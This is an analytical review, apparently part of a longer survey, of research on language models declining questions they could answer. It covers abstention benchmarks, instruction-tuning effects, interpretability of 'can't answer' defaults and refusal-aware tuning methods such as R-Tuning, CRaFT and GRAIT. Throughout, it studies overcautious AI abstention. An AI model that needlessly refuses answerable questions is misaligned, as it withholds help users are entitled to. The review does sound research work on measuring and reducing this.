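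Which models appear over-cautious depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o attempted nearly every SimpleQA question, yet it declined most of the answerable questions in RefusalBench. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of needless abstention in LIT-RAGBench, but in the single-passage version of RefusalBench it was the most accurate model at refusing for the right reason (73.0%). The instructions probably explain some of this. RefusalBench told models to give either an answer or one of six codes for particular defects, which made refusal an explicit option, as "I abstain" was in Moon's prompts.

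## Does instruction tuning itself make models decline questions they can answer?

In *WAKENLLM*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) blame instruction tuning for much of models' tendency to decline when a prompt explicitly allows it. The first version of their paper tested older models such as GPT-4o. The October 2026 version reports new experiments on what they call Abstention Inflation, in which models choose "Unknown" for many questions that have a definite answer when the prompt lists it as an option.

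The main experiments use true/false logic questions from two datasets. In FLD, a program generates a list of facts and a conclusion, often nonsensical, and the model must decide whether the facts prove or disprove the conclusion. FOLIO's premises are in ordinary English, and its chains of reasoning are shorter. Ling and colleagues took 500 questions from each dataset, half of them true and half false, and gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model answered each question twice, once with only "True" and "False" as options and once with a third option, "Unknown" (in FOLIO, "Uncertain"). Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

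With the third option, the models declined 34.5% of the questions, and their overall accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The effect was larger on FLD (38.6% to 69.4% declined, depending on the model) than on FOLIO (15.4% to 22.2%). GPT-5.4-nano lost the most accuracy, falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on FLD, where it declined 69.4% of the questions.

These figures may not hold for the models most people use. Ling and colleagues tested copies of the three models run by a partner company, and they warn that these copies perform very differently from the public versions. They say they are investigating the difference.

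Ling and colleagues also added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model declined more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. Difficulty can't fully explain the contrast with true/false questions, because the models rarely chose "Unknown" even on the logic questions, where they got only 50.6% to 73.4% right without the extra option. Layout doesn't explain it either, since relabelling the true/false options as A, B and C changed abstention by at most 6.3 points.

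The contrast may come from what "Unknown" means in each task. In a logic exercise, it means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, and the true/false prompt includes this possibility in its wording ("true, false, or undetermined"). A model that misses a proof therefore has some reason to answer "Unknown". On a medical exam question, "Unknown" is almost never the right answer, and the only change to the four-option prompt was the added option.

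The models correctly chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of 1,800 questions that the facts leave open, or about 1,530, but they also chose it on about 1,035 of the 3,000 answerable ones. Abstention precision is therefore 1,530 / (1,530 + 1,035), or about 0.60, so about four in ten abstentions were mistaken. High recall with many mistaken abstentions is typical of over-abstention. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.22.

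### Would the models have been right?

To find out whether the models could have answered the questions they declined, Ling and colleagues asked those questions again without the "Unknown" option. The models got 66.1% right. Since guessing between true and false gives 50%, Ling and colleagues use a simple formula to separate knowledge from luck. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share α of the declined questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy P when it has to answer is then

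P = α + (1 − α) × ½

which gives α = 2P − 1, or about 32% for P = 0.661.

They call this a strict lower bound, but it depends on the guesses being right exactly half the time. A model may have partial evidence that falls short of knowledge but makes its guesses right 60% of the time. If g is the accuracy of the guesses, the formula becomes α = (P − g) / (1 − g), so α is only about 15% when g is 0.6 and close to zero when g is 0.66.

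The second request also included the models' earlier reply, an instruction to pay more attention, and a statement that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". This gave the models a second attempt at the reasoning and a hint that "Unknown" was wrong, so some of the 66.1% may be answers they found only on the second attempt.

The models' answers from before they had the option to decline give a cleaner estimate. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points when the models declined 34.5% of the questions. If their other answers were as accurate as before, they had been right on about 57% of the questions they later declined (19.8 / 34.5). Putting 57% into the original formula gives an α of about 15%, half the published estimate.

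The abstentions were also quite selective. Without the option to abstain, the models got about 79% of all questions right. With it, they got about 91% of those they attempted right, so they mostly declined questions they would have gotten right only slightly more than half the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on how harmful an error is. At a break-even confidence of 50%, answering those questions would have been slightly better than declining them, but at 75%, declining was better on average.

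The GPT-5.4-nano result on FLD shows the largest loss of accuracy but is weak evidence that the model knew the answers. When it had to answer the questions it had declined, it got 52.5% right, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Ling and colleagues consider this the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model declined more questions (69.4%) than it had originally answered correctly (61.9%). But half of all guesses on true/false questions are right, so 61.9% suggests a lot of guessing. If the model either knows the answer or guesses, the share it guesses is twice its error rate, or about 76%.

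| | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Implied share guessed | Share declined with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 76% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 43% | 42.4% |
| All three models, both datasets | about 79% | about 42% | 34.5% |

In each row, the models declined no more questions than they had apparently been guessing on, so the abstention rates alone don't show that they declined questions they could answer. The rerun does suggest, though, that the declined questions were not exactly the ones they had been guessing on.

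The strongest evidence of over-abstention comes from another of the six model and dataset combinations, where 83.4% of answers in the rerun were correct. That is far above guessing, even allowing for the hint and the second attempt, and it would justify answering at the 75% break-even point too.

One of the paper's worked examples shows how such a mistake can happen. GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether the facts in an FLD question prove that "Kendra is presidential", which takes a chain of five facts. When it could answer only "True" or "False", it found the chain. When "Unknown" was also available, it stopped at the last link, which no fact states directly, instead of deriving it from the other facts. Asked again without the "Unknown" option, it proved the conclusion by a different route. This is over-abstention in the strict sense, and the option seems to have made the model stop searching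 too early.

The other example is less convincing. In this FOLIO question, the premises are that Jack is an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The hypothesis that Jack is a thing and an iPhone is false, because Jack must be human and therefore (if "either" rules out both) not a phone. GPT-5.4-nano answered "Uncertain", and its reasoning was only that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone and that he could be a human who is not a phone. Ling and colleagues say this reasoning already refutes the hypothesis, but it shows only that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premises, which is also true when a question has no answer.

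Without the "Unknown" option, the model answered "False", which it could have reached just by failing to prove "True". Removing "Unknown" therefore makes the question easier as well as forcing a choice. This affects the original answers as much as the rerun, so even the 57% may overstate how many of the declined questions the models could solve.

Ling and colleagues also asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", and let them answer either that the question was too difficult for them or that it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. It was always wrong, since every question had an answer, so users can't rely on a model's stated reason for declining. But "Unknown" already meant that the facts were insufficient, so the models were mostly repeating their first answer, and we can learn little from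 their explanations about which questions they could have solved.

The models' written reasoning doesn't establish whether they had the answers to the questions they declined, either. Ling and colleagues used a smaller language model, which they call a probe, to judge whether each piece of reasoning supported or contradicted the conclusion. Across all answerable questions, the probe could not recover the right answer from 34.4% of the reasoning when "Unknown" was unavailable and 37.0% when it was available. This increase was much smaller than the fall in accuracy, which suggested to them that the models often reached an answer and then overrode it. On the questions the models declined, however, the probe recovered the right answer from 40.6% of the reasoning and the opposite answer from 37.4%. That difference could be due to chance, and Ling and colleagues accept that this evidence doesn't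 show that the models had the answer.

### The "Cerulean" test

In another experiment, Ling and colleagues kept "True" and "False" as options but replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Cerulean" or "Triangular". The models chose the unrelated word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". Across the two words, three models and two datasets, the abstention rate changed by 2.5 points on average and 6.2 at most. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option triggers the abstentions, whatever the option means.

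But the test changed only the label. The instruction still asked whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, so an uncertain model could easily infer that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined" and choose it for that reason. The test shows that the models don't need a familiar word to decline, but it can't distinguish a habit of picking the extra option from real uncertainty. A better control would also remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

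Repeating the questions has the same limitation. Ling and colleagues asked the models the declined questions three more times, and the models declined 66.1% of them all three times. The expected figure would be 8.2% if each abstention were an independent draw at the model's usual rate, so the abstentions weren't random noise. But a question that is too hard for a model once will usually be too hard again, and the models did decline more often as the proofs got longer. Proof length doesn't fully explain the abstentions, because the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on problems that needed only one to three steps.

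*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models decline because they are unsure. The researchers gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers, one of which was always right. They first measured the probability each model gave to its chosen answer and adjusted it to match the model's accuracy on other questions. They then added a fifth option for declining and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671B model and Qwen 80B tended to decline the questions on which their confidence had been low. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the other factors tested, such as the kind of question.

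Kumaran and colleagues also changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B directly. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. Adding it made the model decline less often, and subtracting it made the model decline more often. However, they chose the two groups of questions by how far the model preferred its best answer to the abstention option, so the difference may partly represent the choice to answer or abstain, and not just confidence. This weakens the evidence that confidence affects how often the model declines.

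These results make it less likely that models abstain merely because the option is there, though they concern factual questions and not logic. They don't rule out over-abstention. In Kumaran and colleagues' account, a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, so a model that judges its own confidence well can still decline too often if the threshold is too high. Instruction tuning could set that threshold. The threshold varies between models, since Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, too few to be included in their analysis.

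The meaning of the option can also matter more than the "Cerulean" test suggests. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tests small models that answer questions about images, some of them obscured by fog. One model, Smol-2.2B, chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 96% of the questions about clear images. When the option was "I don't know" instead, it declined 48% of them. Two of the other four models responded in much the same way to either wording, so the effect depends on the model.

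### Comparing models before and after tuning

The three commercial models are all instruction-tuned, so Ling and colleagues couldn't use them to find where the abstentions come from. They turned instead to open models with published checkpoints, and first looked inside OLMo 3 7B with a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally turns only the last layer's output into a prediction. The logit lens does the same with the outputs of earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

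One study compared a prompt that allowed only "PROVED" or "DISPROVED" with one that also allowed "UNKNOWN", and measured how much the second prompt raised the log-odds of "UNKNOWN" against the other two answers. It tested the pretrained base model, a checkpoint after supervised instruction tuning, and RL-Zero-General, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the supervised stage.

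| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Rise at the last layer | Average rise over layers 26 to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Supervised instruction tuning | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| RL-Zero-General | 0.6 | 0.63 |

The rise was by far the largest in the instruction-tuned checkpoint and came mostly in the last eight of the 33 layers. Ling and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning trains the late layers to replace an answer the model already has with "Unknown". But they didn't read a true or false answer from the middle layers, and they acknowledge that they only infer that it is there.

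A large rise in this measure also doesn't necessarily show over-abstention. Instruction tuning teaches models to follow the format a prompt asks for, so a tuned model should give "UNKNOWN" almost no probability when the prompt doesn't allow it. Once the prompt allows it, the log-odds can rise enormously even if the model is still more likely to answer. For example, going from a probability of one in a million to one in ten raises the natural log-odds by about 11.6, but the model would still answer nine times out of ten. The large rise in the tuned checkpoint may therefore partly reflect better instruction-following. The base model also received the prompt as plain text, while the other two received it in a chat format, which could also explain some of the difference.

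The comparison of Gemma 4 models is more useful because it measures actual abstentions. Ling and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions at four sizes, named E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B, on the same true/false questions. At the two small sizes, the tuned versions were more accurate than the base versions but also declined many more answerable questions. Ling and colleagues call this trade-off the abstention tax and define it as

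τ = rise in false abstention rate / rise in accuracy

where both rises are from the base version to the tuned one, in percentage points. On FLD, τ was between 0.8 and 1.5 for the small models, so each point of accuracy gained came with roughly one additional point of false abstention. For the two large models, τ was close to zero.

Ling and colleagues say that at a τ of about 1, the additional abstentions roughly cancel the gain in accuracy. Their other results suggest a smaller loss. Across the three commercial models, each additional point of abstention on the true/false questions was associated with a loss of only 0.56 points of accuracy, because the models would have got many of the declined questions wrong. If the same rate applied to Gemma, a τ of 1 would leave 0.44 of each point gained, and a τ of 1.5 would leave 0.16. This assumes that the accuracy gain used to calculate τ comes from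 prompts without the "Unknown" option. If it comes from prompts with the option, it already accounts for the effect of abstaining, so nothing more should be subtracted. Abstention therefore does offset some of the benefit of tuning, but probably not all of it, even in the small models.

The gap between base and tuned versions closed at the larger sizes because the tuned versions declined less as they grew and the base versions declined more. A τ near zero therefore means only that the large tuned models over-abstain about as often as their base versions, not that they rarely do so. Instruction tuning isn't necessary for this kind of abstention, since large base models also choose "Unknown" on answerable questions. The small base models may have declined less because they were worse at using the third option in general.

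Ling and colleagues attribute the effect of tuning to training examples that mix two kinds of abstention. In some examples, "Unknown" is the right response because the question has no answer. In others, the question has an answer but is too hard for the model. "Unknown" is approved in both cases, so the training doesn't teach the model to tell them apart. The model may instead learn that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever a problem is difficult and the option is available.

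This explanation fits the small Gemma models, but Ling and colleagues didn't test it by changing the training data. They would need to train the same base model on two sets of examples, one with both kinds of abstention and one with only unanswerable questions, and compare how often each version declines solvable problems. Supervised tuning also doesn't always make models more willing to abstain. For example, it hardly changed the abstention recall of the 8B model in the Tülu 3 checkpoints. All the evidence for a link between tuning and Abstention Inflation comes from two families of open models on true/false logic, a task where "Unknown" is a standard answer.

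### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found another way a tuned model might come to decline too often. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that imitates parts of Haiku with units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the names of sports. They could then trace which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model produced a response, and check the result by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

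When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. The response depended on a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a premise or says it has too little information. Features that are active in nearly any conversation between a human and an assistant directly strengthened this group, and the researchers conclude that "can't answer" is Haiku's default response to a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the "can't answer" features further.

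When Haiku was asked about Michael Jordan, however, features related to Jordan activated features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the strength of the known-answer features. Haiku named a seemingly random sport when they strengthened these features in the Batkin question, and it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" when they weakened them in the Jordan question.

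That second result is the closest the study comes to showing over-abstention, since Haiku knew the answer and stopped giving it. It suggests that over-abstention could arise naturally when a model knows a fact about an obscure person but barely recognises the name, because the known-answer features might be too weak to overcome the default of declining. This might explain why Claude Opus 4 refused to discuss the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, though Opus 4 is a different model.

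Lindsey and colleagues don't report a natural case of Haiku declining a question it could answer. Haiku also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the known-answer features, so the abstention had probably prevented an error. They did trace a natural case of the opposite mistake. Haiku recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which partly suppressed its default of declining, and then credited him with a well-known paper he didn't write. The mechanism seems to depend on whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the particular fact.

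The account is also incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their examples come from those successes. They studied only a few questions and did not measure how often Haiku declines questions it could answer.

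The researchers also do not track the default through training. They attribute Haiku's caution to finetuning, partly because it behaved differently when they gave it text to continue outside the chat format. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". The chat format therefore changes the response, but this test does not identify which training stage created the default.

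Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, have better evidence on that point because they compared a base model with its tuned version. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, they found one internal direction that was active for names the model knew facts about and another that was active for names it didn't. When they strengthened the unknown-name direction in the chat version, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. So the model seems to learn to recognise familiar names during pretraining, and instruction tuning appears to connect that existing signal to declining. As with Haiku, the change was artificially strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity in those layers.

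Not every tuned model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small instruction-tuned model. It declined 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended, and Kazei thinks cues such as a recent year triggered the refusals. On the 296 questions about earlier events, it never declined, though it was wrong more than half the time. Its default was to attempt an answer, almost the opposite of Haiku's.

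Kazei also pushed the model's internal state away from the direction linked to refusal. Most of the refusals turned into wrong answers, while answers that had been right stayed right. For these questions, at least, the model had rarely declined when it knew the answer. The study is a single-author preprint, and the model graded its own answers, although a second grader with web search substantially agreed with the grades.

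The difference between the two defaults may come from the tuning data. According to Kazei, Llama 3's developers included a stage that generates refusals for questions the model answers confidently but wrongly, while the report on Qwen3 describes nothing similar. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers also used examples that encourage refusals.

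## Why does training on "I don't know" spread to questions the model can answer?

Refusal-aware instruction tuning teaches models to decline questions they got wrong, but the models usually also start declining questions they used to get right. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some supported by experiments that retrain a model on altered data and others only by correlations.

### How refusal-aware tuning works

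Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Ask the pretrained model each question in a training set once.
2. Compare the replies with the answer key, and sort the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
3. Write a target response for each question according to its group, and fine-tune the model on the mixture.

In the original version of R-Tuning, every target contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer altogether, and later researchers mostly do that. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) even describes R-Tuning as assigning targets such as "I don't know" to questions outside the model's knowledge. Replacing the answer makes over-abstention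 worse for the user, who loses an answer that a needlessly "unsure" model would still have given with a warning.

After the training, three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters declined 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions, such as those that contradicted common sense or involved made-up concepts. The same models declined only 1% to 35% of them after ordinary tuning on correct answers. Every training question had a correct answer, so the models had extended "unsure" from questions they got wrong to questions nobody could answer.

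The main scores can't show whether the models also became less confident on questions they could answer. Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the questions a model didn't decline. Their other measure, average precision, checks whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, so it would stay the same if confidence fell for every answer but their order didn't change.

### Similar questions with opposite targets

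Suppose a model gets the birth years of two Scandinavian composers, Niels Gade and Franz Berwald, right about half the time each. Asked once about each, it correctly gives 1817 for Gade but says 1801 for Berwald, who was born in 1796. The training target for the Gade question is then "1817" and the target for the Berwald question is "I don't know", although the model was equally likely to get either one right. Any two questions like these have a 50% chance of getting opposite targets.

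Fine-tuning can't teach the model a rule that fits both targets, because nothing in its knowledge separates the two questions. Suppose that a share s of such questions has "I don't know" as the target, and that the model gives this response the same probability q on all of them. The part of the average loss that depends on q is

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = s. If "I don't know" is the target for 60% of these questions, the model gives it a probability of 0.6. A model that always gives its most probable response will then decline every question in the group, including those it would have got right. It may decline them all even when s is only 40%, because the other 60% of the probability is spread over several possible birth years, each less likely than "I don't know". This calculation is idealised. A real model can memorise some of its training questions, but that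 doesn't help it with new ones.

### The default for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a prediction of this kind in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a model learns a single "blind guess" for all the training questions it knows little about, because this lowers its loss even when it can't learn the individual answers. In supervised tuning, the best blind guess matches the mix of targets in those unfamiliar examples. The model falls back on this guess when it is later given other unfamiliar questions.

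In one experiment, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The target answer was B for half the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half, while the familiar questions used all four letters equally. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to an even split between B and C.

They then tuned the model on three versions of TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. To measure familiarity, they sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones.

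- When every target was the correct answer, the tuned model answered familiar questions mostly correctly and gave more and more wrong answers as familiarity fell.
- When the unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as the target, the model was still mostly right on familiar ones and increasingly declined the others.
- When the data contained just as many "I don't know" targets but these were not tied to familiarity, the model's responses no longer varied with familiarity.

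The last two versions differ only in where the "I don't know" targets are, so their placement must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that badly placed targets make a model decline questions it knows. If a trainer asks the model each question only once, which targets become "I don't know" depends partly on luck, so ordinary refusal-aware data is probably between the last two versions. Kang and colleagues found similar defaults in models tuned by reinforcement learning, where the default depended on the reward for abstaining.

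### A strict standard for what a model knows

Asking each question several times makes the sorting less random, but the trainer still has to decide how often the model must be right to count as knowing the answer. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B Chat. In their main setting, a question counted as known only if all ten answers were right. For every other question, the target response was a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

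A question that the model answered correctly nine times out of ten therefore had a refusal as its target. By Chow's rule, declining such a question is worthwhile only if one wrong answer does more harm than nine right answers do good. Some of the over-abstention here was taught directly by the targets rather than spreading from other questions. Cheng and colleagues found that the model declined more readily when more questions had "I don't know" as the target.

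They report that the tuned model could tell whether it knew the answer to up to 79% of the test questions. This score combines correct answers with refusals of questions the model didn't know. With the ten-out-of-ten standard, declining a question that it usually gets right counts as a success, so the score hides some over-abstention. Even by this standard, supervised tuning made the model too conservative, and it declined some questions it had always got right. (Preference tuning reduced the problem.)

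In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) quote these results as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the model didn't train on. The model lost more than a third of its correct answers on each. The starting points may not be ordinary accuracy, though, because the untuned Llama 2 7B Chat got 54.0% of TriviaQA right in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. The 45.05% may be the share of questions it got right all ten times, in which case the fall would count only answers it reliably knew.

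### Static and dynamic conflicts

Zhu and colleagues propose two causes for these losses, and a method called CRaFT that is meant to reduce both. They call the situation in the composer example a static conflict, because two questions that look nearly the same to the model have opposite targets. To look for such pairs, they recorded the model's internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers from its last hidden layer. They compared representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. Their conflict rate is

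(number of "I don't know" questions that have a close match among the questions that kept their answers) / (number of "I don't know" questions)

where a close match means a similarity above a set threshold, such as 0.97. When they sorted questions by correctness alone, the rate was substantial across the models and datasets they tried. But the rate only shows that opposite targets sit close together in the training data. It doesn't show that the tuned model wrongly declines because of those pairs. A larger set of kept answers also raises the rate, since each "I don't know" question has more chances to find a match.

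A dynamic conflict arises when the model becomes able to answer a question during tuning, but the target is still "I don't know". To see how often this might happen, Zhu and colleagues used rehearsal training, a short round of tuning on questions the model already answers correctly and confidently, and then measured its correctness on all the questions again. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability the model assigns to the right option. Llama 3 8B Instruct started below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions, and its correctness rose on 3,571 of them, or 69%.

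This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts any rise, so it includes a question whose correctness went from 0.02 to 0.03, even though the model still can't answer it. Correctness rose on only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or higher. If low values mostly rise and high values mostly fall, the rehearsal may have made the model's probabilities less extreme without teaching it anything. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, only 12% to 22.5% of the questions below 0.5 improved.

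### What CRaFT changes

CRaFT selects its training questions using correctness, certainty and the change in correctness during rehearsal. Certainty measures how strongly the model favors one answer, right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, it is highest when all the probability is on one option and lowest when the four options are equally likely. For open questions, it is the average similarity in meaning between ten sampled answers.

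CRaFT selects questions in two steps. It first discards low-correctness questions on which the model improved during rehearsal, because these could cause dynamic conflicts. It then keeps the original answers for the high-correctness questions with the highest certainty, and uses "I don't know" for the remaining low-correctness questions with the lowest certainty. This leaves out the doubtful cases in between. In the composer example, the model was equally uncertain about both birth years, so CRaFT would probably not keep the answer to the Gade question. The selection also tends to leave out questions that the model gets wrong with high certainty, so the model gets little practice in declining them.

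Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT with sorting by correctness alone, and with versions that used only one of the two filters. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, as percentages of all questions.

| Training data | MMLU: right / wrong / declined | TriviaQA: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0.0 |
| Sorted by correctness alone | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 |
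| Certainty filter only | 57.5 / 15.3 / 27.2 | 49.1 / 18.0 / 32.9 |
| Rehearsal filter only | 62.1 / 18.4 / 19.5 | 43.0 / 11.2 / 45.8 |
| CRaFT (both filters) | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |

All the questions have answers, so the last figure in each cell is also the false abstention rate. On MMLU, this rate was 37.1% with CRaFT and 14.5% with sorting by correctness alone, even though CRaFT was meant to reduce over-abstention. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT gave fewer right answers than the simpler method in seven of eight comparisons. It also gave fewer wrong answers in seven of the eight.

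Each filter removes one kind of conflict from the training data, so these versions test the two proposed causes by intervention. The results for static conflicts are mixed. The certainty filter raised the share of correct answers on open questions by 4 to 5 percentage points for both models, as the explanation predicts, but lowered it by 4 to 6 points on multiple-choice questions.

The evidence for the dynamic conflict is weaker. If "I don't know" targets on newly learned questions caused much of the over-abstention, removing those questions with the rehearsal filter should have brought back some right answers. Instead, the share of right answers fell in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 6 points. Discarding so many questions also changes the training data in other ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict. Still, it provides little evidence that dynamic conflicts made the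 models lose many right answers.

### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CRaFT is better, because it has a higher Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) in all eight comparisons. They define the score geometrically. Each model is a point on a graph, with its share of right answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other. A line from the origin through the untuned model marks where it would end up if it declined questions at random, losing right and wrong answers in equal proportion. A tuned model scores above zero if it has fewer wrong answers than that line allows. The definition simplifies to

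THS = C − W × (C₀ / W₀)

where C and W are the tuned model's shares of right and wrong answers, and C₀ and W₀ are those of the untuned model. For CRaFT on MMLU, this gives 53.3 − 9.6 × (66.8 / 33.1), or about 34, against about 20 for sorting by correctness alone.

In this form, THS is a scoring rule that deducts marks for wrong answers. Each error loses C₀ / W₀ marks, so the break-even confidence equals the untuned model's accuracy on the questions it answered. For Llama 3, that is 67% on MMLU, 81% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 40% on Natural Questions. The score therefore penalises errors most heavily where the untuned model was most accurate. On ARC, CRaFT raised the THS from the simpler method's 12.2 to 21.4, although right answers fell from 79.4% to 74.1% and wrong ones only from 16.2% to 12.7%. If an error lost as many marks as a right answer gained, CRaFT would score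 lower than the simpler method on that test.

On MMLU, CRaFT gave 10.6 points fewer right answers and 12.0 points fewer wrong ones than the simpler method of sorting by correctness alone. If the other answers stayed the same, the simpler method would have answered about 47% of the newly declined questions correctly. Declining them is slightly better than answering if an answer is worth giving only above 50% confidence, and clearly better if the threshold is 67%.

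### Examples that teach declining in general

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much training on one example affects others. An example's gradient describes how the loss on that example would change if the model's weights changed. Training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradients of two examples point in similar directions, training on one also lowers the loss on the other.

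For each "I don't know" example, Zhu and colleagues estimated how strongly it would teach the model to decline other unknown questions and how strongly it would teach it to decline known ones. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.886 on MMLU, so the examples that best taught the model to decline unknown questions were largely the same ones that taught it to decline known ones. The researchers suggest that this overlap may contribute to over-abstention, and say that their method can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The correlation alone doesn't establish how much the overlap contributes.

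GRAIT first selects the "I don't know" examples that best teach declining. During tuning, it gives more weight to those that affect unknown questions more than known ones. When this weighting was removed, the share of right answers fell in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers hardly changed. Llama 3 tuned with the complete method still declined 42.7% of MMLU questions, more than with CRaFT, and got 50.4% right and 6.9% wrong.

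GRAIT normally keeps answers only for the questions that the model gets right most reliably. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues instead kept answers for known questions chosen at random, or for the ones the model gets right least reliably, which resemble the unknown questions more and so create more static conflicts.

| Known questions in the training data | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
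| Most reliable | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| Random | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Least reliable | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

The least reliable questions made the model decline the least, the opposite of what we would expect if static conflicts were the main reason for needless abstention. This is likely because borderline questions that keep their answers in training teach the model to answer when it is only moderately sure. Without them, the training data has answers only where the model is very sure and "I don't know" elsewhere, so the model learns a high threshold for answering. Conflicting targets may therefore make a model worse at choosing which questions to decline without making it decline more overall.

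The ratio of examples in the training data probably also contributes to this spread. CRaFT and GRAIT both used four "I don't know" examples for every kept answer. By the earlier calculation, a model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would give "I don't know" a probability of 0.8 on every question. Neither paper varies this ratio in its main comparison, so its effect remains a prediction.

How far abstention spreads seems to depend on how tuning changes the weights, as well as on the training targets. In the CRaFT experiments on TriviaQA, tuning changed all the model's weights, and sorting by correctness alone led Llama 2 and Llama 3 to decline 40% and 41% of the questions. The GRAIT experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With the same sorting rule and the same number of training questions, the models declined 12% and 15%.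 Llama 2 then got 52.2% right, close to its original 54.0%, compared with 41.3% when all its weights changed. These results come from two different papers, so other differences between the experiments could contribute.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

The experiments described so far used training sets built to teach abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of abstention in an ordinary instruction-tuning set, using 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data and four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each example, they estimated how giving it slightly more weight in training would change the model's likelihood of abstaining on 300 questions it should decline. They then selected the 1,600 examples predicted to increase abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to reduce it most, each 2.5% of the data.

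Some of these examples are easy to understand. Those predicted to encourage abstention included a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with the reply that she is fictional. Those predicted to discourage it included a question asking whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", which the original response answered with a confident comparison.

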